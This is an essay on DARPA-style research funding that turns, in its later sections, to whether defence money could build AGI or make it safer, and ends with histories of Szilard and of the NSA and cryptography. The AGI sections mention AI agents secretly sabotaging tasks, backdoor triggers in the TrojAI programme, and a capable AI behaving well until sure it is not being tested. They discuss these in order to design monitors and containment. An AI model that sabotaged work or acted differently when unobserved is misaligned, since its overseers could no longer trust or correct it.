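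DARPA often pays several teams to attack the same problem in different ways, because it doesn't know which approach will work. Windham calls this a portfolio policy. Teams may also do different parts of one job. Elliott ran a programme to develop AI that could understand a small group of people well enough to coach it. Some teams built the AI, others studied the psychology of groups, and a single separate team designed the experiments and ran the tests, so nobody who built the AI had to judge it.

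Programme managers follow the work closely. Elliott's programmes gathered all their participants, sometimes as many as 200 people, every six months and held group calls up to five times a week. He also spent whole days visiting individual teams. DARPA can write the option to stop into the award. In a 2025 solicitation, it reserved the right to pay for a second phase only if the first went well enough.

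DARPA narrowed the field of contractors for Have Blue in this way. By the summer of 1975, only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs. Lockheed, which was not on DARPA's original list, had joined by offering to do the early work without pay. It then won the only contract for the next phase, which began in 1976, and its test aircraft flew successfully in 1977. The Air Force took over the programme and received the first F-117A stealth fighter in 1981.

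DARPA can keep funding a team that misses a milestone, although popular accounts often say it cuts off any team that does. Some directors have ignored the original milestones, which can turn out to be unrealistic, while others have let program managers change them only with formal approval. According to Windham, a program manager first tries to help a struggling team learn from the problem and adjust. If the work still produces nothing, the agency stops it and spends the money elsewhere. A team that needs more time but no more money can request an extension up to 30 days before its contract ends (DARPA (2025)).

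This flexibility is risky because the person who judges a programme is often the one who thought of it. DARPA has no separate evaluation office and relies instead on office directors, a yearly review of every programme, and staff turnover. When a program manager leaves, a successor who didn't pitch the programme can decide whether to continue it.

One of Elliott's projects shows why a good manager may need to abandon a plan that is on schedule. He had spent $10 million or $12 million over four years on older language software that extracted claims about cause and effect from documents. When large language models arrived, he replaced nearly all of it with a model that, on the first attempt, worked as well and in some cases much better. He regards this as a technical failure. The plan made sense when he pitched it, but he hadn't foreseen how fast the field would move. A team that kept to the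 original milestones might have met all of them and still delivered obsolete software.

### How much a programme costs

The President has asked Congress for $5.039 billion for DARPA for 2027, about 17% more than the agency has for 2026. Winchell says roughly a third of DARPA's spending goes to small businesses and companies new to defence work, a third to universities, and a third to larger organisations that build complex or classified systems.

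In 2016 DARPA had about 220 government employees, including nearly 100 program managers, who together ran about 250 programmes. Its budget the year before was a little over $2.9 billion. That is nearly $12 million per programme per year, or $35 million to $58 million over three to five years. If the agency still has 250 programmes, the 2026 budget would give about $52 million to $86 million. These figures are crude, because the budget also pays for seedlings, prizes and staff, and because building an aircraft costs far more than writing software. But they are accurate enough to show that a typical programme costs tens of millions of dollars.

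With 250 programmes and 100 program managers, each manager would run two or three on average. Elliott took on many more and counts this among his mistakes. He says that even with good support staff, things start to get missed when one person tries to manage eight programmes this closely.

### Short programmes, long problems

DARPA's programmes are short, although people often describe the agency as unusually patient, as though it paid one team for decades to reach a distant goal. In 2016, programmes lasted three to five years on average, according to DARPA's *Our Research*, which also warns that once a programme ends, the people who ran it have usually moved on and may not be available to answer questions.

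DARPA can be patient because it starts one programme after another on the same problem. If a programme produces promising results, the agency may fund a follow-up, perhaps with new teams and a new program manager. If it fails or its results suggest another direction, DARPA can stop or change course without breaking a long-term commitment. DARPA kept computer networking a priority in this way from the 1960s to the 1980s, and the work led to the internet. Winchell mentions an optical atomic clock that took four successive attempts before private industry could take it over. He also describes a decades-long search for a substitute for human blood, in which researchers learned something from each failure about how to preserve or replace blood.

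This kind of persistence seems to matter a great deal. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied ten DARPA programmes to find out why some technologies reach users. The two most important factors in its report, *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), were demand from the military or business and a link to an area in which DARPA had a sustained interest.

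However, a series of short programmes gives researchers much less security than a long one. A team with a twenty-year problem may have to win four or five competitions and convince a new program manager each time that the problem still deserves money, with no guarantee that there will be a next programme. Universities and companies also have to preserve much of the knowledge, because few of DARPA's technical staff stay long enough to remember the previous attempt.

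### The arithmetic of long shots

It can be reasonable to fund projects that will each probably fail if there are enough of them and a single success would be valuable. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose an agency funds twenty projects at $50 million each, and each has a 5% chance of success. If the projects are independent, so that the failure of one says nothing about the others, the chance that all twenty fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 36%. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

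1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The agency has spent $1 billion on projects that each had a 95% chance of failing, but more likely than not, at least one will succeed.

Now suppose that the first $5 million of each project pays for an early test. The agency runs all twenty tests for $100 million, drops the fifteen weakest projects, and spends the remaining $45 million on each of the other five:

(20 × $5 million) + (5 × $45 million) = $325 million

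If the tests never eliminate a project that would have succeeded, the chance of at least one success is still 64%, at about a third of the cost. The agency could run the process three times, with sixty different projects in total, for $975 million, which would raise that chance to about 95%. Agencies use seedlings and phased contracts to try to get this kind of saving.

A real test would sometimes reject a project that would have succeeded. If it rejected half of these, each project's chance of passing the test and then succeeding would fall from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of at least one success from 64% to 40%. This poor test could still be worth using. Three rounds of twenty projects each would cost slightly less than funding twenty projects in full, and would give a 78% chance of at least one success.

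| Method | Projects started | Cost | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund every project in full | 20 | $1 billion | 64% |
| Test first, lose no winners | 20 | $325 million | 64% |
| Test first, lose half the winners | 20 | $325 million | 40% |
| Three rounds, lose no winners | 60 | $975 million | 95% |
| Three rounds, lose half the winners | 60 | $975 million | 78% |

The figures for three rounds assume that the agency can find sixty ideas as good as the first twenty, which may be optimistic in a small field.

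### What breaks the sum

The chance of at least one success depends heavily on the assumption that the projects are independent. Suppose instead that all twenty rely on the same scientific idea, which has a 10% chance of being right. If it is right, each project has a 50% chance of success, and if it is wrong, they all fail. Each project still has a 5% chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 10%, because the extra projects don't help if the shared idea is wrong.

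Projects in the same field usually share some assumptions, so they can fail together. The language models that made Elliott's software obsolete would have done the same to other projects that used similar methods. An agency can reduce this risk by choosing teams that disagree about how to solve the problem. DARPA does this, but its program managers also hold meetings where rival teams share what they have learned. These meetings probably make each team better, but they may also lead the teams towards the same approach.

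Early tests can also lead an agency to cancel a project that would eventually have worked. Corona, the programme that produced the United States' first spy satellites, began as a CIA and Air Force project in which DARPA took part. Winchell notes that the first thirteen flights either carried no payload or failed. The fourteenth, in August 1960, took clearer photographs than U-2 spy planes had in years of dangerous flights. A rule that ended funding after five or even ten failures would have ended Corona. Its backers kept going because they badly wanted the pictures and could learn from each failed launch. But most projects that fail thirteen times are bad projects, so Corona's success doesn't mean that an agency should always persist that long.

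The sum also leaves out what a success is worth. Twenty projects with a 5% chance each will produce one success on average, so spending $1 billion on them is worthwhile if a success is worth more than that. With the perfect early test, a success only has to be worth more than $325 million. But nobody can confidently say what the stealth fighter was worth, because that depends on how the 1991 Gulf War would have gone without it attacking heavily defended targets. Research that prevents a disaster is even harder to value, because nobody observes the disaster it prevented.

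The 5% figure is made up, and the answer depends heavily on it. With twenty projects, the chance of at least one success is 33% if each project has a 2% chance of succeeding, and 88% if each has a 10% chance. An agency that doesn't know its success rate can't use this arithmetic to decide how many projects it needs.

### How the other agencies differ

Governments have copied DARPA several times, and the copies also use temporary managers and outside teams. They differ most in who uses the results.

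IARPA, founded in 2006, is the closest copy of DARPA, but it serves the US intelligence agencies. According to IARPA's *Seedlings*, its small early projects typically last nine to twelve months and cost less than $1 million. The agency particularly emphasises measurement, and often has independent teams test what its researchers produce. In 2011 it set up a tournament in which five research teams forecast world events, such as elections and wars, and were all scored in the same way. After two years, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four. Few research fields allow such a clear decision, which was possible here because each question had an indisputable answer within months.

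ARPA-E does similar work for the US Department of Energy and began funding projects in 2009. DARPA has what Elliott calls a built-in customer, the military, which has a large budget and may accept a high price for a large advantage. ARPA-E's projects usually have to find buyers in the open market, where a new battery competes with cheap ones that already work. ARPA-E therefore employs advisers who help research teams plan how to sell what they invent. It also had to win political support without a defence mission or a long record of success. Windham says it did so partly by being open about its decisions and giving useful advice even to applicants it turned down.

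Britain's ARIA has no single customer. It belongs to neither the defence ministry nor the intelligence services. Its programmes range from robotics to climate science, and one is on AI safety. Parliament created it through a 2022 law, with £800 million in initial funding. Its programme directors each choose a broad area of research and design a programme within it, often with a budget of around £50 million. They can also give grants of up to £500,000 to unusual ideas in the same area.

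The British law allows ARIA to give particular weight to ambitious research that carries a high risk of failing, and it prevents ministers from dissolving the agency for ten years. DARPA has no such guarantee and relies on its reputation. The protection is sensible, since an agency that takes large risks may have little to show for its first five years. But the law also exempts ARIA from freedom of information requests, which makes it harder for outsiders to find out how many of its projects fail and what it learns from them.

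Attempts to copy the model do not always succeed. The US Department of Homeland Security set up its own version, HSARPA, which soon collapsed. According to Elliott, people who worked there say a large part of the problem was the lack of a clear mission. Without one, a program manager has no good way to decide which risks are worth taking.

### Does it work?

The successes that supporters of the model usually cite, the internet, stealth aircraft and satellite navigation, can't show how often DARPA succeeds. An agency that has run hundreds of programmes over nearly seventy years should have some famous successes even if it chooses badly.

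Research on DARPA tends to have the same bias. Cheney and Van Atta examined nine cases and admit that they did not choose them at random. They picked programmes that were easy to learn about, which favours those DARPA has publicised. They also found that atypical programmes are common, which makes it risky to generalise from nine.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020) lists several DARPA failures, including the Falcon hypersonic vehicle and the Launch Challenge. DARPA lost contact with both of the Falcon gliders it tested, in 2010 and 2011. The Launch Challenge, a prize for companies that could put small satellites into orbit at short notice, ended in 2020 without a winner. A short list of failures or successes isn't enough to estimate a success rate, which requires counting all the programmes and deciding what happened to each.

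In 2015, GAO tried to find out how many of the 150 programmes that DARPA had successfully completed between 2010 and 2014 had led to technology that someone used. It could not give a reliable figure because DARPA had defined and recorded its results too inconsistently. Even a reliable figure would have overstated the agency's success, because the 150 did not include programmes that DARPA had abandoned. GAO recommended regular reviews of each programme's plan for getting its technology to users. The Pentagon declined to order them and said that DARPA already discussed the subject throughout a programme.

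In partial defence, Elliott says that few programmes fail completely, because even one that misses its goal usually advances the field. That may well be true, and the work on blood substitutes is a plausible example. But one could say the same of almost any research programme, so it is weak evidence that DARPA's way of working is better than another agency's.

Researchers have studied ARPA-E more rigorously. *Patenting and Business Outcomes for Cleantech Startups* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 startups that the agency funded in 2010 with several other groups, including applicants it had rejected. The funded startups patented more than every comparison group, at about twice the rate according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not detectably better than other clean technology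 startups, as measured by investment, survival, and whether the company was acquired or went public.

The study is better evidence than a list of famous inventions because it includes companies that failed and a comparison group. But with only 25 funded startups, it could easily miss a moderate difference in business success. The advantage in patents could also come partly from ARPA-E's skill at picking inventive companies, which might have patented a lot without its money. ARPA-E objected that the study left out startups that grew from university research the agency had funded. Anna Goldstein, the lead author, viewed the business results more favourably. She said that critics of ARPA-E assume high-risk projects must do worse than ordinary ones, and that the study found they had not.

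Traditional funders tend to favour proposals with high average scores from reviewers, so an idea that one expert loves and another thinks is hopeless can lose to one that both find fairly good. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, a paper by Goldstein and Michael Kearney, used ARPA-E's internal records to examine how individual managers choose projects. The managers were more willing to fund proposals that divided the reviewers, especially if at least one reviewer rated the proposal highly. Giving managers this power therefore leads an agency to fund more uncertain ideas. Because the study looked at how managers choose projects, it can't establish whether those ideas produce better results.

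A US National Academies committee that reviewed ARPA-E thought the agency was taking enough risk and recommended that it keep its high-risk culture. Physics Today's *Threatened energy research program gets high marks* reports that the committee also wanted a better way to measure progress and a record of the lessons from every project, including those the agency had stopped. The advice about stopped projects applies to DARPA too. If a failed project is supposed to be justified by what it teaches, someone has to record the lessons before the people who learned them leave.

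On this evidence, the model makes it easier to fund unusual ideas and probably helps some of them become inventions. There is much less evidence that it gets the inventions into use, which seems to depend heavily on whether there is already a customer. Stealth had one in the Air Force, though it was reluctant at first, while many of ARPA-E's startups had to find their own buyers. The results for energy companies also may not apply to other kinds of research. Goldstein told the University of Cambridge that agencies of this type are built around missions, and that there is no evidence the model would work well for funding science in general.

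## Could defence research funding produce AGI or make it safer?

The US military has funded AI research almost since the field began, and some of the researchers it paid expected to build something like AGI. In 1962 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider joined ARPA (now DARPA) to run its new computing office. He mostly chose people rather than projects, giving large grants to a few centres, such as MIT, Stanford and the Carnegie Institute of Technology, and letting them largely decide what to work on. Herbert Simon, a leader of the Carnegie group, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

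Simon was wrong, but the funding produced other advances. Licklider also backed Doug Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute. Joshua Elliott told Statecraft that everybody in computing thought Engelbart was a lunatic. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the mouse, on-screen word processing, and a video call in which he and a distant colleague worked on the same document. Some of these took decades to become common. A funder that wanted a military product within three years would probably have turned him down.

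The Mansfield Amendment, which became law in late 1969, barred the Pentagon from paying for research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. Congress relaxed the wording a year later, but DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, kept moving from open-ended grants towards projects with a military purpose and a deadline. In 1971 it began a five-year programme to build a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, met the target in 1976. But it could handle only a narrow range of sentences and ran far more slowly than people talk, and DARPA did not fund a follow-up. A project can therefore meet its target without producing anything its sponsor wants.

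### The billion-dollar attempt

DARPA's most ambitious AI programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. It was partly a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government effort to build intelligent computers. DARPA wanted to advance a whole field at once, with new chips going into new kinds of computer that would run new AI software. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes three applications meant to appeal to the armed forces: an assistant for Air Force pilots, battle management software for the Navy, and robotic vehicles for the Army.

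The robotic vehicle made slow progress. In 1985 it followed about a kilometre of road at 3 km/h. Two years later it was several times faster but still far from anything the Army could use, and DARPA ended the project before the end of the decade. AIWS judges that the whole initiative missed its main goals but met some specific targets, while War on the Rocks writes of its "eventual collapse". Both descriptions are fair, since the initiative produced nothing close to a general machine intelligence but helped to pay for early parallel computers and better speech recognition. Related DARPA work led to DART, a program that helped the US military schedule transport during the Gulf War of 1990–91.

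One reason was that the computers of the time were far too weak. Another was that the parts of the plan depended on each other, so a late chip or a weak vision program could hold up everything built on it. The AI software in many of the projects also relied on rules that experts wrote by hand, which worked badly in situations the experts had not foreseen.

Yet DARPA also paid for some of the early work on neural networks. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon trained a small one to steer a van, partly with the agency's money. Much larger neural networks now dominate AI, but no amount of DARPA funding could have turned Pomerleau's into AGI at the time, because the necessary computers and data did not exist.

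Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, wonders what might have happened if the initiative had supported networking instead. He notes that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web during the same period with almost no financial support. But the web ran on the internet, which DARPA had spent years helping to create. The comparison is weaker evidence that DARPA should have stayed out of AI than that nobody can predict which research will matter.

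### A small funder among giants

Today the computers and data exist, but DARPA's budget is too small to pay for them. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of DARPA's entire 2026 budget in less than four days. Defence Blog reports that the Pentagon has separately asked Congress for $4.2 billion in 2027 for its own AI infrastructure, a budget line that did not exist the year before. That is about 1% of what the four companies spent in 2025.

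About 70% of DARPA's programmes used AI, machine learning or autonomy in some form in March 2024, according to ASDNews' *DARPA Aims to Develop AI, Autonomy Applications Warfighters Can Trust* (2024). But a programme can use AI without advancing it. Stephen Winchell, the agency's director, credits a $2 billion investment that DARPA announced in 2018 with laying the groundwork for today's systems. That claim is hard to accept in full, because Google researchers had already published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017.

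Zoldi reports Winchell as saying that DARPA isn't trying to compete with frontier developers. This is sensible if AGI mainly requires larger models and more chips. If it requires a new idea, a small grant could matter, as the grant to Engelbart did. But a company with hundreds of times more computing power could copy a published idea and finish first. Defence research money might therefore bring AGI closer, but it is unlikely to pay for the project that builds it.

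Safety research is much cheaper. DARPA, the National Science Foundation and CAISI started a joint programme called AI Forge, which pays universities to research interpretability (finding out why a model behaves as it does), control (making a system reliably do what people intend) and adversarial robustness (resisting deliberate attacks). Each first-round project can receive up to $1.5 million for a year of work, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. A hundred projects at that limit would cost $150 million, about 3.5% of DARPA's 2026 budget. The site lists 129 universities but no active projects or published results yet.

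Several of the 15 research problems in DARPA's research agenda, *AI Forge* (2026), would be familiar to people who worry about AGI. *AI Forge* calls for a secure environment that can contain an AI agent even if the agent's goals differ from its operator's, and for tests that still work when a model has learned to recognise when it is being tested. One stated aim is to prepare for human control over "future, more capable AI systems". Researchers who want DARPA to take an interest in AGI safety may find that it already pays for much of the relevant work under other names.

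### What can an agency add?

DARPA's main argument for AI Forge, that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no quick profit, is only partly right. Frontier developers employ interpretability and control researchers, and a company that sells AI agents has a strong commercial reason to stop them from misbehaving. Companies have less reason to study systems they didn't build, to share useful methods with rivals, or to make an agent keep secrets while it works across several levels of military classification. An agency adds most by working on important problems that companies are unlikely to solve soon.

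Shared tests are a good example, since customers may doubt a company's tests of its own products. In IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began in 2019, researchers hid triggers in some AI models and asked competing teams to identify the tampered models. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, had teams build automated systems to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in software. The finalists' systems found 77% of the flaws, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier, and repaired 61%. Because every team faced the same problems, the results were easier to compare than companies' own claims.

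Public money can also pay for formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification, a precise description of what it should do. DARPA's HACMS programme used this method to protect vehicles, including a helicopter that could carry a pilot, and the protected systems withstood expert attackers. But the work was very slow. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or about 340 lines per person per year.

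AI makes this much faster because it can search for a proof, which a small, simple program then checks. Nobody has to trust the AI, since a bad proof fails the check. The call cites a 2025 benchmark in which language models had to write software that provably met a given specification. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third.

A proof guarantees only what the specification states, however. It can show that a program never reveals a password, but nobody knows how to write a specification for an AI that "does what people want". Formal methods are therefore more promising for checking the software that AI writes and the barriers around an AI than for proving that a large language model has safe goals.

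DARPA has several programmes near this boundary. CLARA, which took proposals until April 2026, combines machine learning with rule-based reasoning and pays teams as they reach milestones, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* seeks the theory behind groups of AI agents that work without a central controller. SABER, a programme from 2025, is about securing AI for the battlefield. MeriTalk reports that DARPA is also working with each of the armed services to get them to use formal methods.

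### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, Britain's high-risk research agency, has made the largest investment of this kind in mathematical guarantees. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, previously ran HACMS for DARPA.

ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper" for powerful AI. For example, before an AI could control part of a power grid, people would write a mathematical model of the grid and a safety specification, such as a limit on the probability of a blackout. The AI would then have to supply a proof that its plan met the specification, and it could act only if a simple checker confirmed the proof. ARIA hoped that a working example would persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only in this way.

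ARIA had set aside £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, for one non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed. It cancelled the funding in November 2025, just before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, explains that he had come to expect ordinary frontier models to soon gain many of the abilities this work was meant to produce. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have been worth funding. A colleague suggested stopping at once, and Dalrymple and the then chief executive agreed.

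The £18 million went to open-source tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. ARIA then cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and moved its practical work to cybersecurity. In *Safeguarded AI*, the updated plan from May 2026, Ammann says ARIA also made the change because an international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. The plan adds that events had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make dangerous AI openly available.

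ARIA stopped its machine-learning strand because companies were expected to do similar work anyway. This is a good example of an agency ending work that no longer makes sense, but it is also a warning to anyone who wants public money for AI safety. The larger purpose was to persuade the world to put powerful AI behind a gatekeeper, which depended on political agreement that a research agency couldn't secure with funding.

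The results so far are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. Of the 22 theory projects ARIA lists, 15 are active and seven have closed. The agency is also funding eight cybersecurity projects, the first of which were due to start in September 2026. It is too early to say whether the programme will succeed, and its most important results may come after it ends, if other people use its tools.

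### Two proposals before DARPA

DARPA's eight Heilmeier questions show why AI safety is easier to fund than AGI. One team might ask for about $50 million over four years to build AGI, and another for a few million dollars to build a monitor that catches AI agents secretly sabotaging their work.

| Question | Build AGI | Catch sabotage by AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| What are you trying to do? | Passes in plain words, but has no agreed finish line | Passes |
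| How do people do it now? | Passes: companies train ever larger models | Passes: people and other models watch the agents, and can miss things |
| What is new? | Fails without an idea that the companies lack | Depends on the team |
| Who would care? | Passes easily | Passes: anyone who relies on AI agents |
| What are the risks? | Fails: the worst ones come from success | Partly passes: a weak monitor could create false confidence |
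| What will it cost? | Fails: nobody knows, and it may exceed DARPA's whole budget | Passes, if the team can get access to good models |
| How long will it take? | Fails: there is no reliable estimate | Passes for existing models |
| What are the tests? | Fails | Passes for existing models, but not for AGI |

The question about risk usually concerns what could go wrong with the research. AGI research could go as planned and still produce a system that nobody can control, or start a race to build a more powerful one. To answer the question honestly, a programme manager would have to include safety in the programme from the start.

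The AGI proposal does worst on the tests. A midterm test might require the system to score 50% on a broad test of human abilities. But OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% on one such scale, and that score doesn't show whether the rest requires a few small improvements or a new discovery. Harpy had a similar problem, because its score was accurate but didn't show much about how useful the system would be.

The team could make its proposal much easier to test by narrowing it, for example to a method that learns a new task from a hundredth of the data that current models need. An independent group could check the result within months, so the project would suit a seedling. The team would no longer be proposing to build AGI, but its method might help somebody else build it, and DARPA would have to consider that when it answered the question about risk.

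The safety team can write much better tests. Another group would give AI agents instructions, hidden from the monitor, to sabotage some of their tasks, and the monitor would have to find the sabotage. Halfway through the project, the testers could repeat the test with a stronger model and new kinds of sabotage. ARIA's cybersecurity projects already work somewhat like this. In each eight-week cycle, a team spends six weeks building and verifying a piece of software, then independent attackers spend a week trying to break it. The team spends the last week studying the results and choosing a new target.

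The team would also have to say how many false alarms it would accept. Suppose that AI agents take a million actions and 100 of these are sabotage. A monitor that catches 95% of sabotage, and wrongly flags only 1% of innocent actions, would produce:

0.95 × 100 = 95 correct alarms

0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 9,999 false alarms

Fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real, and the people investigating them might soon stop paying attention. A team that reported only the 95% figure would make a nearly useless monitor look excellent. A better target would include both a minimum detection rate and a maximum number of alarms per day.

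Even a good result on this test wouldn't show that the monitor would work on AGI. The testers can plant only the kinds of sabotage they think of, in models that already exist. A more capable AI might find a method they missed, or behave well until it was sure that nobody was testing it. The most important test needs a system that doesn't exist yet, and running it for the first time on a real AGI might be dangerous. The safety team should therefore promise a better monitor for current agents, and evidence about how quickly its performance falls as the agents improve. DARPA could fund that work, but the result wouldn't be a solution to AGI safety.

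### Does military money bend safety research?

Safety research funded by a defence agency may lead to better weapons, and the AI Forge agenda gives some reason to worry about this. It defines control as getting AI to carry out human intent, and an autonomous weapon that reliably obeyed an unlawful order would meet that definition. The agenda also calls for ways to correct an agent without disrupting "fast-paced mission operations". That requirement could favour methods that rarely interrupt the AI over slower ones that give people more time to think.

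Military and civilian needs overlap. Neither an army nor a hospital wants an AI agent that ignores instructions, leaks secrets or misbehaves when nobody is watching. The overlap is weakest on who should control powerful AI and what they should be allowed to do with it. An agency that serves the Pentagon has little reason to pay for research on how to limit the Pentagon's use of AI.

Contracts can reduce the problem. DARPA says that its awards for fundamental research carry no publication restrictions, export controls or citizenship requirements, although it may restrict other work, such as details of how military systems perform, to protect national security. AI Forge projects must be fundamental research, and their results should normally be licensed for anyone to use. But only US citizens and permanent residents may lead these projects, and every foreign participant, including permanent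 residents, must complete extra paperwork. These rules could deter some foreign AI safety researchers at American universities.

Even when rules protect the publication of results, the agency still chooses most of the research questions. The rules also can't stop armed forces from using published work, since an open licence lets any army use it. Some safety researchers would welcome military use. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a LessWrong post, calls the programme a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military systems. If armed forces are going to use powerful AI anyway, making it more reliable could prevent accidents. But it could also make commanders willing to use AI where they would otherwise have kept a person in charge.

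Researchers who take the money can protect themselves best before they sign, by insisting on the right to publish, refusing classified follow-up work, and keeping a civilian funder for questions a defence agency won't support. Licklider's researchers needed fewer such precautions because he let them choose much of their own work. AI Forge projects last a year and have to address a problem from the agency's list, so a researcher whose most important question isn't on that list will need another source of money.

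## What happened when scientists brought the state in early before?

A researcher who wants DARPA funding for AI safety can read the terms and look elsewhere if they are bad, but some earlier scientists had to deal with the government before it had any terms to offer, because their field was new and few outsiders understood the danger. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* compares three such fields by when each lost its freedom from government control. Physicists lost theirs at Los Alamos, where the United States designed the atomic bomb, and biologists lost theirs in 1976, with federal rules on genetic engineering. Mathematicians kept theirs until around 1980, when the NSA began to intervene in cryptography research. The physicists and biologists had approached the government themselves, but in cryptography it was mostly the NSA that made the first approach.

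### Szilard and the atomic bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If the neutrons from each split atom split more than one other atom, the reaction would grow by itself, perhaps fast enough to make a bomb. He applied for a patent and in 1936 gave it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. This was his first approach to a government, and it came too early to have any effect. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, finds that the patent played no part in Britain's later decision to take atomic weapons seriously.

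In December 1938, the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Szilard, by then in New York, asked other physicists not to publish work that pointed towards a bomb. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused. In April 1939 his team published measurements showing that each split released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on the subject and the war office began a project.

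Szilard then sought the American government's support for uranium research, so that Hitler would not be the only one with a bomb. He helped Albert Einstein write a letter to President Roosevelt, which Einstein signed in August. Alexander Sachs, an economist who informally advised the President, delivered it on 11 October. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, Roosevelt was at first noncommittal and worried about finding the money, but Sachs won him over at breakfast the next day. A week later the President wrote to Einstein that he had set up a board made up of the head of the Bureau of Standards and representatives of the Army and Navy (Roosevelt (1939), in *President Roosevelt’s response to Dr. Einstein*). In November the board recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for more experiments (Library of Congress (2020)).

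Not much happened for the next three years. Ord calculates that the United States spent $15 million on the bomb in that time, and $1.8 billion in the three years after that. In 1941 British scientists sent over the MAUD report, which concluded that a bomb was feasible. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American committee, filed it without showing it to his own scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist on the British project, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results, and both men pressed Washington to act. General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942, and by June 1944 the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people.

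Historians disagree about how much Szilard's letter contributed to this. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has "no doubt" that it was vital. Katja Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and concluded that the 1939 committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015). The spending figures fit Grace's view better. The letter could say only that a bomb was conceivable, whereas the MAUD report gave officials reason to think one would work in time for the war.

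### What Szilard could not change

Germany surrendered in May 1945, so the fear that had brought many scientists into the project no longer applied. Szilard wanted to influence how the United States used the bomb. He met James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, who told him that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. Ord calls this a terrible reason to drop a bomb, but large public projects normally create this kind of pressure because officials need something to show for the money they have spent.

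On 1 June 1945, a government committee on the atomic bomb concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later, seven Chicago scientists, including Szilard, responded with *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), which warned that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years and argued against a surprise attack. The committee had its own panel of four leading scientists, set up partly to calm discontent in the laboratories, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The panel considered demonstrating the bomb without killing anyone, but reluctantly decided that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

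In July, Szilard and 69 co-signers petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms. Groves had already started looking for evidence against Szilard. The museum says the petition passed through two other officials to Groves, who held it until August, when an assistant to the Secretary of War filed it as secret. Ord says it went through Byrnes, but both agree that Truman never saw it. Truman also never saw a poll of the Chicago scientists. *Unexpected Opposition* reports that only 15% of them wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective, while 46% preferred a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender.

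Szilard had no way to make anyone listen. The Army controlled the factories and the finished bombs, and secrecy prevented him from appealing to the public. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. The scientists had more success after the bomb became public. They campaigned against military control of atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress gave control to a civilian commission.

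### Cryptographers and the NSA

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a method that let two people who had never met agree on a secret key over an open line. This began public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic. A year later, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT developed the RSA method. Until then, governments had done most of the serious work on codes, in secret. Hellman had tried to avoid a conflict by asking the NSA which topics to leave alone, but its staff wouldn't tell him.

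*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) gives the fullest account of what followed. In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, warning that papers at its coming symposium might break the law on arms exports. Meyer worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. The agency's director denied any attempt at suppression, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, and the government took no action. Professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would defend the presenters if necessary.

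The Patent Office also imposed secrecy orders on two inventions, an encryption device by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin and a cheap voice scrambler by three engineers in Seattle. Davida faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he told anyone but federal agents how his device worked. After public protests, the government lifted both orders in 1978.

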